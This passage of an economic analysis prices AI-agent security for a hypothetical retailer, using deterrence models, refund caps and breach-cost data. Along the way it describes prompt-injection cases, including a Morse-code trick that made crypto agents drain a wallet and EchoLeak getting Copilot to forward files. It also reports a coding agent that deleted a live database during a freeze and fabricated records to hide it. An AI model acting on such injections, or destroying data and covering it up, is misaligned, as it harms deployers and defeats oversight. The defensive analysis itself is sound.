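As before, the firm spends nothing if λθ is 1 or less. Above 1, defence grows in step with deployment, and the probability of a breach settles at 1/√(λθ) however widely the firm uses AI. Each unit of deployment then costs √(λθ) − 1 in defence and √(λθ) in remaining expected loss. Once the firm allows for both, its best deployment is

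α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Value rises with capability (θ) at a constant rate, while the security burden rises with its square root, steeply at first and then more slowly. If λ is above 1, the burden grows faster than the value until θ reaches λ, so the firm uses less AI as the AI improves. With λ and μ both at 2, deployment falls from 1.50 when θ is 0.5 to 1.00 when θ is 2, then recovers to 1.68 when θ is 5. The effect disappears if the firm can upgrade its AI without giving it more authority. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) contains a simpler version of this idea, that people who cannot limit a loss in advance are likely to give an agent only low-stakes tasks.

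Buying defence lowers the probability of a breach, but with diminishing returns, and the firm must buy more of it whenever it deploys more AI. Reducing λ lowers both the remaining loss and the amount of defence worth buying. With θ and μ at 2, cutting λ from 2 to 0.5 reduces the security burden on each unit of deployment from 3 to 1. Deployment triples, profit rises ninefold, and the firm no longer needs any AI-specific defence. These gains exclude the cost of reducing λ. Choi treats λ as something a firm inherits, because access rules and divisions between databases take years to build, and shows in an appendix that a rational firm may leave part of the problem unfixed. The difficulty of reducing λ is a bigger obstacle for a hospital with decades-old systems than for a retailer that only has to change a setting.

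Choi illustrates the model with IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, setting λ = 1 at the global average of $4.88 million. Capability and readiness are both 2, so a firm with no security risk would choose a deployment level of 4. The last column gives the best deployment level for society if a regulator can restrict deployment but cannot make firms buy defence.

| Industry | Average breach cost | λ | Deployment the firm chooses | Assumed loss to others per $1 of the firm's loss | Best deployment for society |
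|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $3.48 million | 0.71 | 2.62 | $0.30 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $5.56 million | 1.14 | 1.98 | $0.50 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $6.08 million | 1.25 | 1.84 | $1.00 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | $9.77 million | 2.00 | 1.00 | $1.50 | 0 |

In this illustration, the financial and healthcare firms would also turn down an upgrade from θ = 0.5 to θ = 2. Choi does not offer these figures as forecasts. Each industry's position depends on setting the global average to 1, and the losses to others are assumptions.

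The direction of the result on outsiders is more certain. A firm ignores losses that fall on others, so it never deploys less than is best for society and usually deploys more. If a regulator could also dictate defence, it would not need to restrict deployment so severely, and Choi's formula for financial services would give 0.53 instead of 0.26. Choi therefore prefers rules that limit the damage from a breach, such as least-privilege requirements, to caps on the use of AI.

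### What a refund cap costs the retailer

One objection to limits is that much of an agent's value comes from its authority. An agent that can only draft refunds for staff to approve saves much less work than one that issues them. Least privilege is also hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list in advance what it will need. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating the coding agent as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

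Human approval has its own weakness. Anthropic reports that users of that coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. When 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the routine ones, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Refunds are easier to judge than computer commands, but staff who approve dozens a day may also stop reading the requests.

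The retailer's agent has a narrow job, so it is possible to put a price on a limit. Suppose the retailer sells $5 million of goods a year. According to NRF's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), from the US National Retail Federation, customers were expected to return 19.3% of online sales in 2025. At an average of $80, that means about 12,000 refunds a year, or $2,600 a day. Suppose also that each refund a member of staff handles costs $6. (Many offshore agents cost less than $3 a case, to judge from a forecast by Gartner (2026), a research firm, but a small shop would probably use its own people.)

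The cap should cover the day's total as well as single refunds. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a design for agents that handle cryptocurrency, sets a budget for the whole session to limit the total loss from transactions that are each acceptable on their own. The retailer could let its agent refund up to $5,000 a day, about twice the normal amount, and have staff handle later requests. If the agent reaches this limit on ten busy days a year, with 30 extra requests each time, the staff reviews cost $1,800. If staff check the records weekly and need a day to react, an attack can run for eight days and take at most $40,000, instead of the $150,000 assumed so far. The table keeps the 20% chance of an attack and the breach function from the Gordon-Loeb example, and assumes that 5% of refunds exceed $200.

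| What the agent may refund by itself | Staff time | Loss from a successful attack | Best spending on other defences | Remaining expected loss | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | $0 | $150,000 | $5,746 | $7,746 | $13,492 |
| Up to $5,000 a day | $1,800 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $7,800 |
| Up to $5,000 a day and $200 per refund | $5,400 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $11,400 |
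| Nothing (staff approve every refund and make no mistakes) | $72,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $72,000 |

The daily limit saves the retailer $5,692 a year. More spending on filters or testing could not match that, because $13,492 is the lowest total the retailer can reach without a limit. The $200 limit costs another $3,600 and doesn't lower the most an attacker can take in a day. To pay for itself, it would have to reduce the loss from an attack to about $12,000, perhaps by making fraud easier to notice. A higher threshold would cost less. For example, the simulated shop in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing agents, sends returns to a manager only above $750 an item or $1,500 an order. Removing the agent's authority altogether would cost far more than any fraud it would prevent.

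Some of the staff time is not really a cost of the cap, because the retailer would need people to take over difficult cases anyway. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87% said that companies using generative AI for customer service must give access to a human.

The result depends much more on what makes up the $150,000 loss. If half of it came from a leaked customer list, the daily limit would reduce the loss only to $115,000 and save the retailer about $130 a year. The retailer would then gain more by letting the agent see only the orders of the customer it is talking to, which takes almost no staff time.

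## The case for spending enough to discourage attackers

A fraudster must spend time finding a wording that makes the retailer's agent pay an undeserved refund, and the search is worthwhile only if the refunds are likely to bring in more than it costs. The Gordon-Loeb model and the argument for refund limits both treat attackers' behavior as fixed. Another approach is to work out the attacker's profit and how much the retailer would have to spend to remove it. If the attacker then gives up, the retailer's loss falls to zero.

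### The attacker's calculation

Economists treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the other sees it before responding. The defender first sets up its testing and monitoring, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. A defender who can predict that response can allow for it when choosing a budget.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply the idea to AI systems. They picture a race to find one weakness, such as a phrase that gets past the agent's rules. If the defender finds it first, no harm follows. If the attacker does, the attacker profits until the defender repairs the weakness. Five quantities describe the race:

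- m, the discovery rate, is how fast the defender's own testing finds and closes the weakness. At a rate of 0.3 a day, this takes 3.3 days on average.
- u, the repair rate, is how fast the defender ends a successful attack. A rate of 0.1 a day means ten days on average.
- v is the attacker's gain for each day that a successful attack lasts.
- r, the search productivity, is how much each unit of effort adds to the attacker's own rate of discovery.
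- c is the cost of a unit of effort, which the attacker pays in advance.

An attacker who buys a units of effort wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). Winning brings in v a day for an average of 1/u days, so

attacker's profit = (v/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

Each unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. The attacker therefore keeps buying until the last unit earns exactly what it costs, which happens when (v/u) × rm/(ra + m)² = c. Solving for a gives the attacker's best response:

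a = [√(vrm/(cu)) − m]/r

If the bracket is zero or negative, the attacker does nothing. That is the case when

m × u ≥ vr/c

The attacker's first unit of effort earns roughly vr/(mu), and the condition is that this is no more than c. The defender can meet it by finding weaknesses sooner, repairing them sooner, or both.

### What the retailer would spend

Suppose a fraudster could gain $300 a day from the retailer's agent, with r = 0.02 and c = $50. The retailer would lose more, $2,000 a day, perhaps because the fraudster has to sell store credit at a steep discount. Repair takes ten days on average, and the retailer's existing discovery rate is 0.3 a day.

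The fraudster's best response is to buy 15 units of effort for $750, which gives a 50% chance of a $3,000 gain and an expected profit of $750. The retailer has a 50% chance of losing $20,000, so its expected loss is $10,000. Since vr/c is 0.12 and u is 0.1, stopping the attack requires a discovery rate of 1.2 per day, which means finding the weakness within 20 hours on average.

Whether that is worth buying depends on the price of discovery. With repair speed fixed, Majumdar and Chavan find that the defender buys no extra discovery, some but too little to stop the attacker, or exactly enough to stop the attacker. At the retailer's existing discovery rate, extra discovery reduces its expected loss by $16,667 per unit, and this benefit falls to $8,333 per unit as the rate approaches 1.2. The retailer therefore chooses the first option at prices above $16,667, the second at prices between the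 two figures, and the third at prices below $8,333.

| Price of a unit of discovery rate | Rate the retailer chooses | Spending | Chance the attack succeeds | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.30 | $0 | 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.83 | $5,333 | 17% | $3,333 | $8,667 |
| $5,000 | 1.20 | $4,500 | 0% | $0 | $4,500 |

At $10,000 a unit, stopping the attack completely would cost $9,000, which is $333 more than the best plan, so the retailer is better off tolerating some attacks. Even so, it spends 53% of its original expected loss, well above the 37% ceiling. The ceiling does not hold here because the attacker's chance of success can fall to zero.

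These sums are for one weakness, so they are not comparable with the retailer's annual budgets for filters and testing. Majumdar and Chavan chose their own numbers for illustration and did not calibrate them to real attacks. The retailer would find r especially hard to estimate, because it depends on how skilled the fraudster is.

The formula also shows cheaper ways to discourage the fraudster. A refund limit that cut the gain from $300 to $75 a day would lower the required discovery rate to 0.3, which the retailer already meets. Faster repair may also cost less than more testing. If a unit of repair rate cost $5,000, the retailer could cut the average repair time from ten days to two and a half for $1,500, and the fraudster would give up without any extra testing. For an agent that issues refunds, repair can be as simple as noticing the fraud and switching off the refund tool.

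Repair is valuable even when attacks continue. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, where attacks are very cheap, being able to pay for faster repair as well as discovery cut the defender's expected time under compromise by about 60% and its total cost by nearly 40%.

### Closing every weakness

A deployer might avoid this contest by testing until no weaknesses remain. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this works under four conditions. The number of weaknesses must be finite. Each round of testing must have at least some minimum chance, above zero, of finding each open weakness. The deployer must repair whatever it finds before the next round, and no later change may undo a repair.

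A given weakness survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that any of the N weaknesses survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. Summing this bound over all rounds shows that the work takes at most N/ε rounds on average.

The bound is very loose. Suppose the retailer's agent has 200 weaknesses and each night's test tries one of them at random, so ε is 0.5%. The bound is 40,000 nights, but the true average is about 1,176, a little over three years. If the weaknesses fall into ten families of 20 and each repair closes a whole family, the average is 29 nights. The retailer should therefore prefer repairs that remove a cause, such as a check against the order database, over repairs that block a particular phrase.

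Real testing may not meet the conditions. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Such a test programme can have no chance of finding some weaknesses, in which case ε is zero. Repairs can also stop working, for instance when a developer retrains a model. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every past attack, and some harmless requests that the system must still accept, and rerunning them all after each update. The retailer could do this whenever its vendor changes the model.

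The guarantee fails in a more basic way when the set of weaknesses keeps growing, as it does when a developer lets a model read longer documents or a deployer gives it new tools. Testing may still close every weakness eventually, but some are open at any moment, and an attacker needs only one. If ten new weaknesses appeared each week and each took four weeks to close, about 40 would always be open.

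OpenAI updated the agent in Atlas, its AI-powered web browser, after its automated testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections. But according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, the company thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". OpenAI is trying to deter attackers because it doesn't expect to achieve complete protection.

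### Spending almost the whole possible loss

Deterrence can be far more expensive than it is in the retailer's example. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, the 2022 paper by Austin Ebel and Debasis Mitra, adapts a Cold War model of weapons to computer break-ins. Its defender again moves first, but there is no race to find a weakness. The attacker can make as many attempts as it likes, at a cost of c each, and gains G if at least one succeeds. If s is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, attacking pays only when

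s > 1 − e^(−c/G)

When attempts are cheap, the right side is close to c/G. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering s to this threshold the price of deterrence.

In one of their examples, the defender could lose $100,000, the attacker could gain $70,000 and each attempt costs $3,500, so the threshold is 4.9%. The table starts from a 50% chance that an attempt succeeds, and the first $10,000 of defence slightly more than halves that chance. The middle row shows the budget that the Gordon-Loeb formula gives for a 50% risk.

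| Spending | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of a loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 3.8 | 93% | $92,800 |
| $12,500 | 20% | 6.6 | 78% | $90,700 |
| $73,000 | 4.9% | 0 | 0% | $73,000 |

Spending $12,500 makes each attempt much less likely to succeed, but the attacker responds by making more attempts, and the defender is barely better off. The best budget is 73% of the possible loss. It rises further if the system starts out weaker, reaching about $94,000 when an attack's initial chance of success is 64%. Above about 65%, deterrence costs more than the expected loss, and the best budget falls to zero.

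The firm's total cost is about $95,000 on either side of that line, so it has little reason to prefer one over the other. Ebel and Mitra (2023) add in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* that the true ceiling on spending is the expected loss after the attacker has reacted, which can come very close to the whole possible loss.

Partial spending does more good in Majumdar and Chavan's model because the defender can close a weakness before the attacker finds it. The 2022 model better describes a public chatbot that people can try to fool all day. Suppose each try takes a dollar's worth of a fraudster's time. If a success brings in $5,000, deterrence requires that fewer than one try in 5,000 works. If refund controls limit the gain to $200, the threshold rises to one in 200. The 0.09% success rate (about one in 1,100) that Anthropic reported for injections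 against its latest models would be low enough in the $200 case but not in the $5,000 case. The retailer could also make each try more expensive by accepting refund requests only from customers with a paid order.

### Attackers who never look at the retailer

Both models assume that the attacker knows how good the defences are, but many attackers never check. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more, as with spam. Such an attack has to make money on average across all its targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the same reasoning to explain why most internet users escape harm despite weak security.

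A fraudster might spend $5,000 sending the same hidden instruction to the AI agents of 100,000 shops. If 1% of the agents follow it and each pays out $100, the fraudster takes $100,000. A shop that made itself completely immune would reduce the expected takings by only $1, so the attack would still go ahead.

Deterrent spending is partly wasted if attackers don't respond to it. Suppose the fraudster in the retailer's example puts in 15 units of effort whatever the retailer does. At $10,000 per unit of discovery rate, the retailer's best budget falls from $5,333 to $1,746. If it spent the full $5,333, its total cost would be $10,627, more than the $10,000 it would expect to lose by doing nothing. Spending on faster repair keeps much more of its value. The $1,500 that cuts repair time to two and a half days would still reduce the expected loss from $10,000 to $2,500.

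A vendor or developer is better placed than a retailer to discourage mass attacks, because one repair to a shared product protects every retailer that uses it and reduces the attacker's total takings. The retailer should treat these attacks as a constant hazard and apply the ordinary marginal rule. Herley thinks everyone needs to defend against them.

A fraudster who studies each target must find targets worth the trouble. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, so the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that such attackers need victims whose value is both unusually high and easy to see. A small retailer is an unlikely target unless its agent becomes known for being generous.

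Evidence so far suggests that most attacks on AI systems are indiscriminate or amateur. In a 2026 study, Google searched an archive of the public web, with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for instructions aimed at AI systems. Most were pranks, attempts to get a site recommended, or requests that AI systems stay away. The few attempts at theft were crude. But malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes as a sign of organised tooling. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August. Google's scan did not cover most social media, and it could not show what customers type into a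 shop's chat window.

Google expects AI to make attacks cheaper, which would make deterrence harder. If the attack cost c in the retailer's example fell from $50 to $25, the required discovery rate would double to 2.4. At $5,000 a unit, stopping the attacks would no longer be worthwhile for the retailer. It would spend $6,833 and still expect to lose $3,333, more than doubling its total cost.

Defenders can raise the cost of an attack. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes decoys that lure attacking AI agents into dead ends. In tests, the decoys made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. That increase would be far more than the retailer needs, but it would apply only to attackers who use AI agents.

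### Attackers who do not want money

The visitors who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe for a dollar probably weren't weighing their costs against their profits. Google also found web pages with hidden commands that would delete all the files on a reader's computer, which would earn their writers nothing. Herley's analysis excludes attackers who aren't seeking profit, and Ebel and Mitra leave irrational attackers to future work.

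Majumdar and Chavan's formula can still apply if v stands for what a day of damage is worth to the attacker. For someone who attacks for fun, c may be zero, and then no amount of spending is enough. For a former employee with a grudge, v may be very large. If a day of disruption is worth $3,000 to such a person and the other figures stay the same, deterrence requires a discovery rate of 12, which means finding the weakness within two hours. At $5,000 a unit, the retailer's best discovery budget is only $167, and the attacker still has an 83% chance of success. It is worth paying less for this kind of protection when the attacker is more determined.

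Repair is again a better purchase than discovery. If repair costs $5,000 a unit, the retailer should spend $2,348 on it and nothing on discovery. That would bring the average repair time below two days and cut the expected loss from about $16,800 to $2,200. A daily limit on what the agent can do would help in the same way, because it works whatever the attacker's motive.

A defender can also try to block attackers who will not give up. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, assumes no profit motive and asks how many layers of defence are enough to withstand huge numbers of AI attackers. If each layer fails with probability p, an attempt gets through all n layers with probability p^n. With p at 43%, ten layers keep the chance of any breach in five independent attempts to about 0.1%. Each added layer lets the defender withstand 2.3 times as many attempts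 at the same risk, so nine more layers would be enough for a thousand times as many attempts.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure and need to beat each layer only once. If there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer, or the detection rate would cut that to about one in 100 million.

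These results hold only if the layers fail independently and, against attackers who learn, the defender repairs every broken layer after each detection. A small retailer might manage four or five independent layers, such as a filter, a check against the order database, a refund limit and a member of staff who reads the logs. With five layers that each fail 43% of the time, 1.5% of attempts would get through, and there would be about an even chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds.

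## What attacks have cost deployers and what deployers spend now

Every budget calculated for the retailer so far uses two invented figures that the Gordon-Loeb model requires, a 20% chance a year of a successful attack (v) and a loss of $150,000 (L). The case for limiting the agent depends mostly on L, and the case for deterrence depends on how hard attackers try, which affects v. There are few records of attacks on AI models at small firms, but the available data narrow the range of plausible figures.

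### Thefts, demonstrations and mistakes

In May 2026 an attacker used a message in Morse code on the social network X to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into sending 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok. The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI agents, reports that about 80% of the funds came back after the token's holders identified the attacker, so the final loss was probably $30,000 to $40,000. A cap on transfers would have reduced the loss further.

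Thefts from cryptocurrency agents are unusually well documented because anyone can look them up on a public blockchain. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, whose authors maintain a tool that scans agents' instructions for weaknesses, lists at least six within 18 months. A shop that pays undeserved refunds because somebody altered its help pages or a customer jailbroke its refund agent may mistake the losses for ordinary errors, and has no reason to publish the total. The public record therefore probably understates poisoning and jailbreaks at ordinary firms more than it understates cryptocurrency thefts.

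Researchers' demonstrations do not count as losses, but they show that an attack is possible. The best known exploited EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that was made public in June 2025. An attacker could email a user, and Copilot would forward the user's files to the attacker while summarising the inbox, even if the user never opened the email. Hive Security describes EchoLeak as the first attack of this kind demonstrated on an AI product in general use.

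Some cases are hard to classify. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes attackers extracting data from Microsoft and Salesforce agents through public web forms in April 2026. The OECD lists this as actual harm but names no victim or cost, so the attackers may have been researchers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that broke into Lilli, an AI platform that the consultancy McKinsey built for its staff. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the database, including the instructions that govern the AI. An intruder with that access could have corrupted the advice Lilli gave its more than 40,000 users, but Trout and colleagues report no resulting damage.

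Many of the losses with a known price involved no attacker. An error by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline $812. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. A Minnesota solar company is suing Google, alleging that false statements in AI search results lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Better integrity assurance would not have prevented any of these failures, although access limits and backups could have reduced the damage from the database deletion. A deployer that counts every AI failure as an attack will overestimate v.

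### What surveys and insurers have counted

The best-known estimate of breach costs comes from a yearly study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for IBM, which sells security products. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. More than 20% of the organisations studied reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application, up from 13% in the 2025 edition. Attackers mostly exploited weaknesses in the systems around the model, such as compromised plug-ins and misconfigured cloud services.

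That 20% matches the retailer's assumed v only by coincidence. All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, so the figure is the share of breached firms whose AI systems were a target, not the chance that a deployer will suffer a breach. The study's finding on access controls has a similar weakness. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that in 2026, 92% of firms with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to their AI, down from 97% a year earlier. If most firms without a breach also lack these controls, the figure gives little evidence of how much the controls help.

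The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is a better guide to small firms. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses, including many that had suffered no attack. Among small firms, 46% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, but most of these were only fraudulent emails. About 19% of affected businesses suffered an outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files. Multiplying the two percentages gives a small firm about a 9% chance per year of an attack with such an outcome.

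Those consequences usually cost little. Among micro and small firms that suffered one, the median cost of the worst attack was £560 (about $750), and one firm in twenty reported £14,440 (about $19,000) or more. The attack closest to refund fraud is fraud that follows a breach, which affected 3% of all businesses. The median loss was £110, and the worst tenth of cases cost £12,000 or more. The survey's list of attack types does not include prompt injection or poisoning.

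Insurers count fewer and larger losses. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Coalition received claims from 1.54% of its policyholders in 2025, and that the average claim was $116,000. The data cover more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Together, the two figures give an expected loss from all kinds of cyberattack of $1,786 a year per policyholder, about a seventeenth of the $30,000 assumed for the retailer.

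Trout and colleagues estimated how quickly AI incidents grew relative to AI use. Their incident index averages public incident reports, lawsuits and two developers' reports of abuse on their own services. Their usage index averages measures such as user numbers, the volume of text processed and companies' spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources.

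This is weak evidence about attacks on deployers, because it has only three yearly points, mixes real harm with abuse that developers blocked, and mostly measures consumer use. But it suggests that the difference between risk per use and risk per year matters for v. A deployer whose use grew as fast as the index would see its incidents nearly quadruple in two years, even though each use had become safer. The retailer should therefore re-estimate its yearly risk whenever its agent takes on more work.

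### Why the averages mislead

A few very large losses account for most of the total cost of cyberattacks. In 2016, Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation published a study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents. The mean data breach cost nearly $6 million, but the median was $170,000. The typical incident cost less than $200,000, about as much as the firm's yearly IT security budget and 0.4% of its revenue.

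Recent insurance claims show the same pattern. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. NetDiligence's sponsors included firms that sell help after a breach. Companies with at least $2 billion in revenue made only 2% of the claims but accounted for 51% of the cost, according to the law firm MLT Aikins. Other companies' claims averaged $264,000, according to Scott Insurance's *Cyber Risk*, a broker's guide. A few large claims raise that average, since only 66 of the smaller firms' 8,936 claims reached $5 million but those 66 must account for at least 14% of the total cost of the 8,936. The smaller firms had average revenue of $108 million, more than 20 times the retailer's.

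Firms quite unlike the retailer can also move the averages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the insurer Chubb's average claim from US businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue rose from $2.2 million to $4.4 million in 2025, while the average for small and medium-sized firms stayed stable.

A risk-neutral firm needs the mean cost for firms like itself, not the median, because its expected loss includes rare disasters. Surveys measure that mean poorly. The published percentiles for small UK firms that suffered an outcome imply a mean of at least £1,800, more than three times the median. If the worst 5% of cases averaged £200,000, the mean would be at least £11,000. The estimate therefore depends mostly on about six of the 122 firms that answered the question, which is why the UK government stopped publishing mean costs this year.

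Missing reports distort the figures further. Only 40% of UK businesses reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the firm. Most of the others thought it too minor, which suggests unreported losses are mainly small, but 10% did not know whom to tell. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* warns that the costs are firms' own unaudited estimates. Firms that closed after an attack cannot answer a survey, so the worst losses may be missing too. Insurance claims are instead biased toward large losses, because firms rarely claim for losses smaller than their deductible.

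### What deployers spend

Firms with a dedicated security chief spent about 11% of their IT budgets on security in 2025, down from about 12% in 2024, according to a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. If the retailer spent $100,000 a year on IT, 11% would be $11,000 for all its security, including passwords, backups and staff training. The Gordon-Loeb formula's recommended $5,746 for the agent alone would be about half of that.

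Evidence about AI security is more about plans and practices than dollars. In IBM's main study, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach. In a follow-up with 456 of them in May 2026, 85% planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models can do in cyberattacks. More firms therefore seem to have planned increases in response to news about AI than in response to their own breaches. However, firms may not carry out these plans, and neither figure shows how much of the money would protect their own AI systems.

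Small firms do much less. Of the 31% of UK businesses that use AI, are adopting it or are considering it, only 24% have any security practices for managing its risks. Among small businesses, 41% carried out a cyber risk assessment, down from 48% a year earlier, and 22% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Supplier reviews matter particularly for integrity assurance because a small deployer relies on its supplier to guard against poisoned training data and backdoors. The share of small firms with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, rose from 5% to 12%, and 55% have some insurance against cyber risks.

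These figures cannot show whether small firms spend too little, because a firm with a low expected loss may be right to buy nothing extra. But most organisations that Ipsos interviewed in depth did not prioritise tracking the cost of attacks, so they probably did not set their budgets by comparing spending with that cost.

### Estimating the loss from an agent's own records

A deployer can estimate its losses from what its agent does instead of relying on other firms' losses. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a method based on traces, the logs of an agent's messages and actions during a task. They developed it for pricing insurance, but a deployer could use it to decide when to pay for a check.

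The method begins by classing each action as, for example, reading, writing, sending a message, paying or deleting. It then scores the action:

action score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of scope, uncertainty, timing and traceability)

Irreversibility is 0 for looking something up, 0.8 for sending an outside message, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. Because it multiplies everything else, an agent that only reads gets a score of zero. Timing gives more weight to later steps, and traceability measures how clearly the log would prove that the agent caused the loss. The score for the whole task, R, is 60% the average action score and 40% the average of the worst fifth of actions. The chance of a loss is then

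p = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6R))

This gives 5% when R is 0 and 50% when R is 0.5. The expected loss for that task is p times the likely size of the loss, after adjusting for traceability and the insurance terms.

In one worked example, an agent takes ten actions to repair some code and then change a live customer database without a trial run. Almost all the risk comes from the database change. Xu and colleagues calculate a 22% chance of a loss and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453. But they use only the worst action in place of the worst fifth, which here is two actions. Using both would lower the chance to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. These estimates are rough, since one choice changes them this much.

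Xu and colleagues also applied the method to 1,000 real logs from coding agents, to which they attached assumed customers and dollar values. They compared ways of deciding which tasks to check before the agent did something irreversible. The table gives the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks.

| Rule for checking | Share of tasks checked | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Check whenever the agent uses a tool on a danger list | 25.7% | $5,018 |
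| Check when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the check | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Check whenever a panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

The rule based on expected savings reduced these worst losses by 72% compared with no checks. More accurate insurance prices did not reduce them, because insurance only moves the loss to someone else.

The retailer could apply the same rule to refunds. If a staff check costs $6 and always catches fraud, checking an $80 refund is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 7.5%, and checking a $400 refund when it is above 1.5%. This is more precise than sending every refund over $200 to staff, but it requires estimating the chance of fraud for each refund.

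The method is less useful for estimating the retailer's yearly loss. For customer-support agents, Xu and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a claim per task and an average claim of $13,400, which gives an expected loss of $1,340 a task. At the retailer's 12,000 refunds a year, that would come to $16 million, more than three times its sales. The 10% is based on how often agents fail benchmark tasks, but most failures don't cost anyone thousands of dollars. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar figures are scenarios, not real insurance prices.

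The score also predicts failure only weakly. When Xu and colleagues tested it on 5,000 logs, it ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also captures little of the risk from attackers, because an injected instruction can produce a refund that looks like any other in the log. Xu and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from prompt injection unless the customer has followed specified precautions.

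### Plausible figures for the retailer

The retailer can't settle the question from its own history. If its risk of a loss were 20% a year, it would have an 80% chance of avoiding one in any given year, so it would need 14 years in a row without a loss to rule out a 20% risk with 95% confidence. Fourteen similar shops could learn as much in one year by pooling their records, if one attack was unlikely to hit several of them.

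Until then, the retailer has to use other firms' figures. The table applies the Gordon-Loeb formula from the earlier example to several combinations, assuming the first $2,000 of defence halves the risk.

| Source of the figures | v | L | Expected loss | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK small firms, lowest mean that fits the survey | 9% | $2,400 | $216 | $0 |
| Coalition's claims | 1.54% | $116,000 | $1,786 | $0 |
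| UK chance of an outcome, Coalition's average claim | 9% | $116,000 | $10,440 | $2,569 |
| The retailer's original assumption | 20% | $150,000 | $30,000 | $5,746 |
| The same chance, NetDiligence's average for smaller firms | 20% | $264,000 | $52,800 | $8,276 |

The third row is pessimistic because it treats every attack with an outcome as serious enough for an insurance claim. The second row is probably too optimistic for a firm with a new agent. Coalition's policyholders already pay for some security, so 1.54% is the risk that remains with that security in place, whereas v is the risk before the retailer adds any. If the policyholders' defences stop three in four attacks, the risk without them would be about 6% and the expected loss about $7,100.

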